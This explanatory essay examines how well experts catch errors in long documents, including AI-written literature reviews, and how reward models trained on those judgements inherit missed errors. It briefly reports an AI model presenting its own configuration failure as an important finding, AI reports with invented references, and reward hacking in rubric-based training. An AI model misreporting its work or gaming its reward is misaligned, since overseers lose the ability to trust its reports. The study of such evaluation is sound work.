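In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers of open-source projects judge 296 submissions by five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also judged human solutions that the projects had adopted years earlier, and accepted only 68%. Even after adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI submissions that passed the automatic tests.

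With q at about a half, checking has to take less than half as long as writing for delegation to save time, unless repair is quick. It might well be quick, since the models had only one attempt and no chance to respond to comments. The maintainers also recorded how long each review took (V in the delegation rule) and how long they would have needed to write the code themselves (H), but METR's write-up gives no results for either.

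Other figures show how much work there is to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed 7,524 changes to OpenAI's Codex software up to June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI, according to estimates by three AI models. A person could check that much in a day only if checking were several times faster than writing.

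Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from Faros AI, a company that followed 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median duration of a code review rose by 441.5%. Each review may have taken more work, or it may have spent longer waiting in a queue.

Tools may bring the time down again. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that compares a paper's claims with the evidence before a human reviewer reads the paper. In a study of 36 papers, reviewers who used it spent 74% less time and found 9.4 issues per paper instead of 5.6. The same saving would cut the full check of the night-shift review from 30 hours to about 8, below the 24-hour limit. However, the number of issues found doesn't show how many were serious.

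### What workers and headlines report

Wilkins (November 2026) wrote in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* that AI's mistakes were erasing any productivity gains, and presented this as Feigh's finding. But Feigh's article is an opinion piece about other people's studies. Feigh cites one that found real gains in office work, and writes that the studies don't establish that checking imposes a universal "tax" on AI's output.

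Feigh cites METR's trial from early 2025, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. The trial measured their total time, so it doesn't show how much of the delay came from checking. The programmers believed AI had made them faster, which is a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much time they save or lose.

Most workplace figures come from such surveys, often by companies that sell software. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) takes its 11 hours from the average answer of 6,000 office workers. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* cites a figure from Sage, an accounting software company, of 15 or more hours a week spent verifying information and correcting errors. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that workers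 lose four hours a week to AI.

### Familiar texts and expensive phrases

In *Norway's AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) interviewed an editor who estimated that a reporter at the Norwegian newspaper Bergens Tidende needs between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check an AI summary of a story they have just written, and three to five minutes to write the summary by hand. The editor also guessed that one summary in ten needs a fix. The newspaper helps fund Trattner's research centre. With q = 0.9 and H = 3 minutes, delegating saves time if checking takes less than 2.7 minutes, so it saves time even when the reporter takes a couple of minutes to check.

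Trattner contrasts this with a survey by researchers at BetterUp and Stanford, in which 1,150 American employees were asked about AI work that only looked finished. They reported spending nearly two hours dealing with each piece. Those texts were longer, but Trattner thinks the main difference is that the reporter already knows what the summary should say, while an office worker often has to find out first. The two groups differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether Trattner is right, but the explanation fits with how much a judge of literature reviews has to know. A specialist might check ten pages on a familiar subject faster than one page on a subject they have never studied.

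The ocean report shows how much the time per word can vary within a single text. Buck and colleagues spent about 5 minutes per 100 words on its conclusion and about 44 on its section on impacts and risks. Much of this time went into writing, and more people worked on the section about impacts, but the word count would still have been a poor guide to the hours needed.

The two corrections that Buck and colleagues consider most important each concerned only a few words. Gemini's draft included the claim that there was "full scientific consensus" that the currents were weakening, which the scientists contradicted. It also gave medium confidence that human activity was the cause, which they changed to low. Such phrases are quick to read, but judging them takes knowledge of the whole debate. If the night-shift review includes the claim that "most researchers agree" about memory loss, checking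 it could take longer than checking the next fifty claims.

A text can also need checking more than once. Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, interviewed eight researchers who use AI in their writing. Several had trouble keeping a text accurate while revising it, because the AI would move a citation to a different statement or slightly change what a sentence meant. The interviews didn't measure how much checking time this adds, but it could be a lot. If a model rewrites the whole night-shift review after the specialist has spent 30 hours checking it, the specialist has to compare the two versions sentence by sentence or check the new one from the beginning.

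## How many errors do experts find in long documents?

After 30 hours with the night-shift review, the specialist has a list of errors but can't tell from it how many others they missed. Researchers can measure this with a planted-error test. They put known errors into a document, ask experts to assess it and count how many the experts report. Medical journals have run several such tests on their peer reviewers, the outside researchers who advise an editor on whether to publish a paper.

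### Three flawed papers at the BMJ

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analyse a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Their earlier report on the same trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), describes its design. They removed the authors' names from three published papers, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. Each paper described a randomised trial of a way to organise clinical work. The topics, such as medical records and communication, matter in every branch of medicine, so reviewers from any specialty could follow them. The reviewers were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study. Two researchers separately counted the major errors each review identified, without knowing who had written it, and their counts agreed closely (an intraclass correlation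 of 0.91).

On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, so the low averages aren't due to a small sample. Individual reviewers differed considerably. The number of errors they found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9, compared with at most about 1.4 if the differences had been due only to luck.

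*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that the reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on each paper if they had received training and 109 minutes if they hadn't. In all three papers, the error they reported most often was biased randomisation, which means the trial assigned participants to groups in a way that could favour one group. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to expect reviewers to catch most major errors, particularly those about a study's context.

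Between the first and second papers, one group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-taught course and a third got no training.

| Group | Major errors found in paper 2 (of 9) | Recommended rejecting paper 2 | Major errors found in paper 3 (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 2.96 | 84% | 3.18 |
| Self-taught course | 3.14 | 92% | 3.37 |
| No training | 2.13 | 76% | 2.71 |

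In the second paper, the trained reviewers found about one more error than the untrained reviewers, but still missed about six of the nine. Six months later the difference was smaller, and after adjustment for the reviewers' earlier performance it was no longer statistically significant. Cochrane has since reviewed ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concludes that training "may slightly improve" their ability to detect errors.

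Earlier trials had similar results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), a survey of research by AI agents, describes two from 1998. In one, Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn inserted eight weaknesses into a paper. The 221 reviewers who assessed it found two on average, and 16% found none. If every reviewer's chance of catching each weakness had been 25%, only about 10% would have found none (0.75⁸), so some reviewers were probably much less careful or able than others.

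In the other trial, William Baxt and colleagues gave 203 reviewers a fictitious manuscript with ten major errors. The reviewers found about a third of the errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. This omission is especially worrying for anyone who relies on experts to judge a literature review, because a reader could have seen the mismatch without opening another source, and the conclusions are what most people remember.

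Several reviewers find more errors than one. If each found a random 30% of the errors, two together would find 51% and three would find 66%. But real reviewers tend to report the same obvious errors, such as biased randomisation, so they would find fewer than this.

### Does a reviewer stop after finding a fatal flaw?

The error counts may understate what reviewers could have found, because an editor doesn't need a complete list of errors to reject a paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, took part in the BMJ's eight-error test without knowing it, and later described the experience in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. Greenhalgh had told the journal that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more detail, but they never asked. Greenhalgh is sure that many other reviewers would have done the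 same, and Schroter and colleagues concede that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had enough to condemn a paper.

The reviewers' recommendations suggest that stopping early was not the main cause of short lists. Schroter and colleagues considered all three papers so poor that rejection was the most appropriate recommendation. Reviewers who didn't recommend it had no reason to stop early, yet they listed fewer errors than reviewers who recommended rejection. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed its biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Stopping early may well explain why some of the harshest reports listed only a few errors, but it can't explain the short lists in the lenient ones.

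The reviewers' verdicts were still much better than their error counts. For the first paper, 70% of the reviewers who went on to assess another one recommended rejection, as did 58% of those who dropped out. Among untrained reviewers, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper and 74% the third. If two reviewers judge independently and each has a 30% chance of not recommending rejection, there is only a 9% chance that an editor who consults both will find that neither recommends it.

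However, the trial included no sound papers, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have been right every time. Training raised the share who recommended rejecting the second paper from 76% to as much as 92%, but it may only have made the reviewers harsher. To find out, the BMJ would have had to include some sound papers. METR ran a similar check with its software maintainers, who rejected 32% of the human solutions that their projects had already adopted.

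A correct rejection is also less useful to a researcher than to an editor. An editor can send a bad paper back, but the researcher who ordered the night-shift review wants to use it. The researcher may find and repair one decisive error, then use the review with other errors still in it. The share of errors an expert finds therefore matters more to the researcher than whether the expert can tell that something is wrong.

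### How often published papers misstate their sources

The errors planted by the BMJ were in the methods of single trials, so they show little about whether experts notice when a source doesn't support a claim. The best baseline for how often people make this kind of error comes from Baethge and Jergas, who estimate that 16.9% of quotations in the medical literature are wrong and 8.0% are seriously wrong. Most of the studies they used examined peer-reviewed articles, where the errors had got past authors, reviewers and editors.

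A 1985 study by De Lacey and colleagues gives examples of serious and minor errors. One article made a serious error when it stated that immediate memory span stays intact in people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited a source that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

The quotations in the meta-analysis date from 1984 to 2022, and their accuracy neither improved nor declined over that time. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reported a higher error rate, with 25.4% of references faulty and 11.9% seriously faulty, but most of that analysis divided the number of errors by the number of references, not quotations. Articles cite each reference an average of 1.56 times, according to the newer analysis. An article with 100 references and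 25 errors therefore has an error rate of 25% per reference but only 16% per quotation, because it contains about 156 quotations. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 older studies with estimated numbers of quotations, they got 17.0%, almost the same as the new figure.

Baethge and Jergas calculate that another study of the same kind could plausibly find an error rate anywhere between 5% and 46%. An AI-written text with an error rate below the human average of 16.9% is therefore not necessarily more accurate than human work, unless the same people checked both by the same rules. Even with an error rate of 5%, the night-shift review would have 15 wrong claims out of 300.

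Experts can detect most of the serious errors once they open the source. Baethge and Jergas write that double-checking a quotation is often straightforward, and the average kappa was 0.73 in the seven studies that measured agreement between checkers. Whether something counts as a minor error is more a matter of opinion. Jergas and Baethge found only one study that measured agreement on minor errors separately, and its kappa was 0.26.

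Serious misquotations probably reach print mainly because peer reviewers don't open many of the sources. A reviewer who spends two hours on a paper hardly has time to look up more than a few. Jergas and Baethge recommend that editors and reviewers make spot checks. If 8% of quotations contain a serious error, comparing 20 random quotations with their sources would reveal at least one such error 81% of the time.

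### Invented references that passed expert checks

Experts have also missed many invented references, although these take less expertise to find than misquoted ones. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, published a check of the roughly 4,800 papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference. It reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 papers, about 1% of the total. Several reviewers had assessed each of these papers. The organisers replied that they had told reviewers to flag invented references, and that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

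The organisers are right that a paper's experiments can be sound even if one of its references is false, but any claim that depends on an invented source is unsupported. GPTZero's figure covers only the invented references that remained after acceptance, so it doesn't show what share the reviewers caught.

Governments have also paid for reports with invented references. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars for a report to Australia's employment department on the welfare compliance system. The report cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model for part of the work. Chris Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, became suspicious because the report credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of, on a subject outside that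 colleague's field. The department said the corrections didn't change the report's recommendations. Later that year, journalists found invented references in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador.

Rudge's knowledge of the field helped, but anyone who searched for the book would have found that it didn't exist. These cases are evidence that people often don't check references, even when asked to, not that experts can't recognise false ones. Peer reviewers normally assume that authors have read what they cite, but readers shouldn't assume this about an AI system.

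### Errors that experts miss while looking at them

Experts can also miss errors in a paper they have read. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues sent a paper to 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. The paper had two versions, identical except that one reported that a treatment had made a difference and the other that it hadn't. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference, and gave the methods higher marks in the other version.

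The reviewers of the positive version were presumably just as capable of finding errors, so their expectations must have affected how hard they looked. Specialists could likewise check an AI-written literature review less carefully if it reads well and reaches a conclusion they already believe.

Telling people to look for errors doesn't solve the problem. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a test in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a published report of a clinical trial, although they knew they were supposed to look for them. Some of these were impossible percentages. In a group of 200 patients, for example, each patient is 0.5%, so a figure of 20.3% can't be right. Noticing this takes only simple arithmetic, but the reader has to think of doing it for every number.

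### What carries over to AI-written work

There is little direct evidence on how many errors experts find in AI-written reports. Gusev and Bernal Neira's survey covers several studies in which people judged papers by AI research systems, though newer models have since surpassed the ones those systems used. In a study by Gaddipati and colleagues, ten of 37 manuscripts from such systems passed an automated review, but human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work. Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent six days to work on open research problems, and experts rejected both of its papers. In an evaluation by the developers of ScientistTwo, a Google system, nine human reviewers rated 33 of its papers as on a par with accepted human ones. These verdicts don't show what share of the errors the reviewers found, because there is no complete list of the errors in the papers.

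Another study in the survey comes closer to measuring how many errors experts find. It compared an AI agent's check of 340 statistical claims with a human audit of the same claims, and the two agreed on 86% of them. A third check resolved the roughly 48 disagreements and found mistakes on both sides. The human audit therefore contained errors even though the task was narrow and well defined. The audit and the agent may also have made the same mistakes on claims where they agreed.

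Gusev and Bernal Neira also had groups of AI agents do research, and estimate that fully reviewing the output would take months. They report no major scientific error in the part they have checked so far. How reassuring this is depends on how likely they were to catch such an error. A reviewer with a 30% chance of catching each major error will miss all three in 34% of papers that contain three (0.7³).

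People who check AI work could estimate what share of errors they catch by having a colleague plant some in the work. Suppose a colleague secretly puts ten false claims into the night-shift review, and the specialist finds three of them along with six real errors. If the real errors are as hard to find as the planted ones, the specialist has found about 30% of those too. By the same calculation as for the fish in the lake, the review contained about 20 real errors, and about 14 remain. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones.

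The BMJ's figure of 30% does not apply directly to the night-shift review. Schroter and colleagues caution that their results may not apply even to other kinds of medical study, and their reviewers would not normally have received papers with so many errors. A specialist with a week and all 120 sources should do better than an unpaid reviewer with two hours. But the night-shift review's errors may be rarer and harder to find, since many show up only when someone opens the source. The finding that one careful-looking expert report can leave out most of the serious errors probably still applies, because it doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

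The trials also don't show how often experts notice that a literature review has omitted an important study. Researchers could test this fairly simply by taking a good published review, removing every mention of one major study, adjusting the conclusions to fit and asking specialists to assess the result.

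## Do experts agree on which literature review is better?

Nobody has a list of all the errors in a real literature review, so researchers can't count how many experts miss. They can instead ask experts which of two drafts is better. This is an easier question, because an expert who would struggle to score a draft out of ten may still see that it is better than another. But the verdict is useful to other people only if another expert would probably reach the same one.

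### How LitReview Arena works

LitReview Arena, the platform on which 105 researchers compared literature reviews, is the closest test of this. Zhao and colleagues took its topics from survey articles on AI that other papers had cited more than 50 times. Before judging anything, the researchers filled in a questionnaire about their fields, their publications and at least five papers they knew well, so that each of them would receive familiar topics. They then saw two drafts side by side, in random order and without the authors' names, and answered five questions:

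- **Coverage:** which draft cites the more complete set of relevant works?
- **Claim support:** which draft's citations better support its main claims?
- **Structure:** which draft organises earlier work so that a reader can see how the approaches relate?
- **Research suggestions:** which draft identifies more important and less obvious gaps?
- **Overall usefulness:** which draft would a researcher rather start from?

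For each question, a judge could choose either draft, call it a tie or say that both were bad. The last option matters because the better of two drafts may still be unusable. Judges were told not to reward fluent prose, long reference lists or stock phrases about future work. They had to write down their reasons and could look up sources.

These reasons show that experts sometimes notice omissions. In a smaller test on biology, one judge compared Claude Opus 4.5's draft on the brain's dopamine system with another draft and preferred the other's coverage, because Claude's never explained that the field has no unified account of how the system works. Someone new to the subject would be unlikely to know this.

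Across about 3,000 judgements, human drafts came first on all five questions. When judges picked a winner between a human draft and an AI draft on overall usefulness, they chose the AI draft in 208 of 904 cases (23.0%). In the abstract, Zhao and colleagues attribute this figure to the strongest systems, but elsewhere they attribute it to all the AI systems together, some of which were weak.

### From ratings to win probabilities

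Zhao and colleagues ranked the nine AI systems and the human authors with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entrant a strength s and assumes that A beats B with probability s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). An entrant three times as strong as another should therefore win 75% of their comparisons. A tie counts as half a win for each side. They report the results as Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, an entrant d points behind its opponent wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

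Human drafts are rated 1,669 for overall usefulness, and the best AI system, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, is rated 1,449. The 220-point gap means GPT-5.2 has a 22% chance of beating a human draft.

This is close to the 23% that the AI systems won together, but the two figures are inconsistent. If GPT-5.2 won 22% of the time and the other eight systems won less often, their combined rate would be below 22%. If each system had met human drafts equally often, the formula would predict a combined rate of only about 5%. The paper's appendix doesn't give the divisor of 400, and it gives a starting rating of 1,500, although the published ratings average 1,000. Ordinary Elo updates move points from one side to the other, so they would have kept the average at 1,500.

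The published ratings therefore probably don't use the usual scale. If the comparisons were equally frequent, a divisor of about 1,300 would reproduce the 23%, and GPT-5.2 would then win about 40% of the time. The order of the ratings is better evidence than any probability calculated from them.

### Agreement on the whole but not the parts

Zhao and colleagues also compared the verdicts of experts who had judged the same drafts.

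| Question | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 0.861 |
| Coverage | 0.833 |
| Structure | 0.639 |
| Claim support | 0.556 |
| Research suggestions | 0.556 |

They write that experts agreed more often than two AI judges did on structure and research suggestions, but their table shows the opposite, with 0.747 and 0.739 for the AI judges. They also conclude from the 0.861 that the experts' verdicts are mostly not noise. That is fair for overall usefulness and coverage, but the figures for claim support and research suggestions could be close to chance.

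How close the experts' agreement score of 0.556 is to chance depends on how ties were counted, and the paper gives no rule for comparing two experts. When Zhao and colleagues compared an AI judge with an expert, they gave half a point whenever the expert had called a tie or said that both drafts were bad. If they scored two experts the same way, random choices would score 0.5, and 0.556 is hardly better. If they instead counted only identical verdicts as agreement, random choices would score only 0.25, assuming judges used all four possible verdicts equally often.

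The sample may also have been small. All five figures are consistent with 36 comparisons, with 31, 30, 23, 20 and 20 agreements, and they are unlikely to all fit by coincidence. With 36 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for claim support would run from about 0.40 to 0.70. But the difference between 20 agreements and 31 would still be too large to attribute to chance.

### Correcting for chance

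Cohen's kappa makes it easier to compare such figures. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that would have been possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This measure of agreement is 1 when experts agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculated it for a much larger set of comparisons in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They had 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, compare 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. At least three experts judged each pair and had to say which report they preferred overall.

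Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the average kappa was 0.412. From these figures, chance agreement works out to (0.714 − 0.412) / (1 − 0.412), or about 51%, close to the 50% expected if two people each picked one of two reports at random. The experts therefore agreed about 20 percentage points more often than chance, out of a possible 49.

All three experts chose the same report in 57.8% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. A simple model fits the observed agreement. Suppose one report in each pair appeals more to experts, and each expert independently picks it 83% of the time. Two experts would then agree on 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72% of pairs, and three would be unanimous on about 58%. A majority of three would pick the more appealing report 92% of the time. So a small panel can reach a fairly stable verdict even if two experts disagree on more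 than a quarter of pairs.

Agreement also depended on the subject. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If chance agreement was about half in each subject, experts agreed on roughly three quarters of the pairs about law and two thirds of those about the arts. Lv and colleagues think this is because claims about law and science are easier to verify, though the reports may also have differed more in quality in some subjects.

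Their experts had a hard task, because the researchers had already removed reports with obvious factual errors, disorganised citations or no coherent reasoning. They kept the best two reports on each question, so many pairs must have been close. LitReview Arena included some very weak systems, which probably made overall usefulness easier to judge in many of its comparisons.

With the same correction, LitReview Arena's kappa for overall usefulness would be about 0.72 if chance agreement was 0.5, and 0.81 if it was 0.25. For claim support, kappa would be only 0.11 or 0.41, respectively. Whatever the rule for ties, the experts agreed much more about which draft was more useful than about whether its sources supported its claims.

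### What does an overall preference measure?

Two specialists might both prefer draft A of the night-shift review to draft B, even though they disagree about which draft's claims are better supported. The one who thinks B's claims are better supported must prefer A for some other reason, which the other specialist may or may not share.

One likely explanation is that judges can assess some qualities without opening a source. An expert can scan a reference list for familiar works in a minute, which may be why judges largely agreed on coverage. Comparing claims with sources takes far longer. At six minutes per claim, checking ten claims in each of two drafts takes two hours. If one judge checks a few claims, another checks different ones and a third relies on how careful the text sounds, they will often disagree about how well the sources support the claims, even if all three are competent.

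An overall verdict can also be more consistent than judgments of individual qualities, because a judge's mistakes partly cancel out. For example, a judge may be too generous about a draft's structure but too harsh about its research suggestions. Another possibility is that the judges recognised the human drafts by their style and preferred them for that reason. The published agreement figures don't separate comparisons between two AI drafts from comparisons with human ones, so we can't tell how much this mattered.

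The verdicts on claim support weren't random, however. The ten entrants' ratings for claim support range from 554 to 1,566, whereas random verdicts would have given them all similar ratings. Hundreds of unreliable verdicts can still show which system is better on average. This helps a developer who wants to rank systems, but not a researcher who has one draft and one expert's opinion of it.

Noisy verdicts can also make two entrants look more alike than they are. GPT-5.2 was 29 points behind the human drafts on claim support, compared with 220 on overall usefulness. It may have supported its claims almost as well as people did, but the gap would also be small if judges often couldn't tell which draft supported its claims better.

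For overall usefulness, experts were asked only which draft a researcher would prefer as a starting point, and they seem able to answer that consistently. A draft with many wrong claims may still be a good starting point if the reader plans to check them. An expert's preference is therefore much weaker evidence that a draft is good enough to cite unchecked.

### An hour per comparison

Experts can disagree even when they spend a long time on each comparison. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations judge work in their own occupation, on tasks that take an experienced person seven hours on average. The judges saw the original request and its files, and ranked unlabelled pieces of work by people and AI models. They spent more than an hour on each comparison on average, and agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

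This level of agreement is almost the same as for the research reports, but the extra time may still have helped. The tasks were different, often involving slides, spreadsheets or designs as well as text, and judges who spent only ten minutes on them might have agreed even less.

An automated grader built by Patwardhan and colleagues agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The difference is larger when measured relative to chance. If chance agreement was 50%, the experts were 21 points above it and the grader was 16 points above it, or about three quarters as far.

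The study also shows that appearance can affect judges' preferences. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and stood out for qualities such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. An overall win doesn't show whether the judge preferred the content or the layout, though professionals have good reason to care about layout, since a client may never read a badly formatted report. The test also wasn't completely blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

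### Narrower questions

Experts agree much more when the question is narrower. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave annotators with PhD-level training a report and a list of specific facts, and asked whether the report contained each fact fully, partly or not at all. Two annotators working separately reached a kappa of 0.841 on 3,695 such questions, about twice the kappa for the preferences between research reports.

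The annotators agreed partly because they didn't have to make the hard decisions, which were whether a fact was true and whether a good report needed it. An AI model had already drawn up the list from Wikipedia, and the annotators judged only what was in the report, without using outside knowledge. Similarly, two specialists would almost certainly agree that the night-shift review omits the largest long-term study if someone gave them the study's title.

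*DRBench Pro* also collected broader judgements. For each of 12 questions, three experts rated six reports from 1 to 10 on breadth, depth and overall quality. Their average ratings for overall quality ranked the reports in much the same order as the coverage scores did, with a correlation of 0.833. But the paper doesn't report how much the three experts differed, and an average can hide disagreement, since ratings of 4, 7 and 10 have the same average as three ratings of 7.

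### Why people win in one study and lose in another

Experts in LitReview Arena strongly preferred human work, but scientists in an earlier study often preferred the AI's. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that searches 45 million open-access papers and writes an answer with citations. Sixteen scientists compared AI answers with 108 written by PhD students and postdoctoral researchers. They preferred OpenScholar's answer 70% of the time when it used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 51% when it used a much smaller model. They preferred the answer from GPT-4o without OpenScholar's search only about 32% of the time.

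| Study | What judges compared | Human version | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Literature reviews | Expert-written drafts | Nine systems together won 23% of comparisons that had a winner |
| Asai and colleagues | Answers to research questions | Answers that took about an hour to write | Experts preferred the AI's answer about 32%, 51% or 70% of the time, depending on the system |
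| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional work | Work that took seven hours on average | The best model won or tied 47.6% of comparisons |

The choice of models can't explain why people did better in LitReview Arena, because its models were newer than GPT-4o. The human baseline is a better explanation. A researcher can hardly read more than a few papers in an hour, and the human answers in the OpenScholar study were shorter and cited fewer works than the AI's. An AI system that searches millions of papers has a large advantage over a researcher with only an hour, but it would have a smaller advantage over an author with time to read the field and decide how to organise it.

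The tasks also reward different abilities, since a short answer can succeed by collecting the right findings, while a full literature review must both collect them and explain how they fit together. In LitReview Arena, the best AI systems scored about 200 points below human drafts on both structure and research suggestions. This suggests that length may favour AI in one study, because a longer answer can include more findings, and people in another, because a longer review is harder to organise.

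The scores aren't directly comparable either, because LitReview Arena excludes ties while GDPval counts them as wins. A model that wins 40 comparisons, loses 40 and ties 20 would score 50% in LitReview Arena and 60% in GDPval.

### Newer models

The 23% is probably out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 with much stronger models, and the gap was already smaller for Open Deep Research, a system designed for research reports. In a side test in LitReview Arena, it was 80 points behind the human drafts on overall usefulness, while the average AI system that could search was about 400 behind. No blind comparison of human literature reviews with those of the latest models seems to exist yet. *DRBench Pro* tested models from summer 2026, and the best, Claude Opus 5, reached 57% of the possible coverage score, but the test included no human reports for comparison.

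Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own work, which includes planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) applied the standards that Epoch AI sets for its employees. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two newer ones in the title, met the employee standard.

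Epoch AI's results don't contradict the studies in which experts often preferred AI work. Experts in those studies chose the better of two pieces, while Epoch AI asked whether a piece was good enough to use. Its results also come from one organisation's tasks, which aren't literature reviews, and that organisation's standards may be stricter than other employers'.

One of the failures shows why a judge needs to check how the work was done. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. Hong and colleagues recognised the mistake, but two judges who read only the conclusions could both have thought the result was interesting.

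### Agreement and correctness

High agreement would not show that experts are right. In the simple model of the research reports, each expert picks the more appealing report 83% of the time. The experts are usually right if that report is also the better one, and usually wrong if it is merely better written and has worse sources. The agreement and the kappa are the same in both cases.

Experts can share a mistake because they have read the same papers, learned the same theory or trusted the same confident tone. Two specialists who have never heard of the largest long-term study of shift workers may both prefer a draft that leaves it out. Zhao and colleagues warn that an evaluator built on expert preferences could favour mainstream styles and fashionable topics over unusual but valuable work.

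Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the trial by William Baxt and colleagues, 68% of the reviewers failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. If two such reviewers judged independently, they would agree about this flaw 56% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²). In about four out of five of those agreements, both would have missed it.

If three independent reviewers took a majority vote, they would miss the flaw 76% of the time, compared with 68% for one reviewer alone. An editor who instead read all three reports and followed up any objection would miss it only 31% of the time (0.68³), because one reviewer who explains what is wrong can be enough to alert the editor.

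## What happens when models are trained on judgements that miss errors?

When developers train a model on experts' verdicts, an error the experts miss in one literature review can affect every review the model writes afterwards.

### From comparisons to a training signal

Training on human feedback usually takes three steps:

1. People compare pairs of outputs. A judge might read two drafts of the night-shift review and prefer draft A to draft B.
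2. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model. It gives each draft a score, or reward, that predicts how much judges would like it.
3. Developers adjust the original model so that its drafts earn higher rewards. The reward model does the scoring, so people never see most of these drafts.

The second step uses the Bradley–Terry model, with which Zhao and colleagues ranked AI systems. If r is a draft's reward and e^r is its strength, the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

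P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Developers look for rewards that make the judges' actual choices as likely as possible. To do this, they minimise the preference loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 if both drafts get the same reward, 0.13 if the chosen draft's reward is two points higher, and 2.13 if it is two points lower. Over many comparisons, the loss is smallest when the difference in rewards matches how often judges choose each draft. If 70% of judges prefer A to B, that difference is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

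The formula contains only the judges' choices, so an error that doesn't change anyone's choice doesn't change the reward. Suppose draft B omits the largest long-term study of shift workers, which the judges have never heard of. The omission doesn't lower B's reward, and B may even read more smoothly because it has no contrary result to explain. If 60% of judges prefer B for that reason, the reward model learns to score it 0.41 higher than A.

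Collecting more judgements doesn't solve this problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise averages out over many judgements, but a bias that the judges share doesn't. In maths and coding, though, a program can often check the answer. Developers then don't have to estimate quality from people's preferences, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

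In the third step, developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *Where and What to Reward?*, with β as the weight of the penalty. In theory, the best solution multiplies each draft's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the draft's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β favours high-reward drafts more strongly.

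### One hundred drafts

Suppose an AI system writes 100 drafts. Sixty are sound, 30 have errors that the judges catch, and 10 have errors that they miss. The judges accept 70 drafts, and 10 of those (14%) are flawed, down from 40% of the original 100. But every remaining error is one that these judges miss, so they could read all 70 drafts again without rejecting any.

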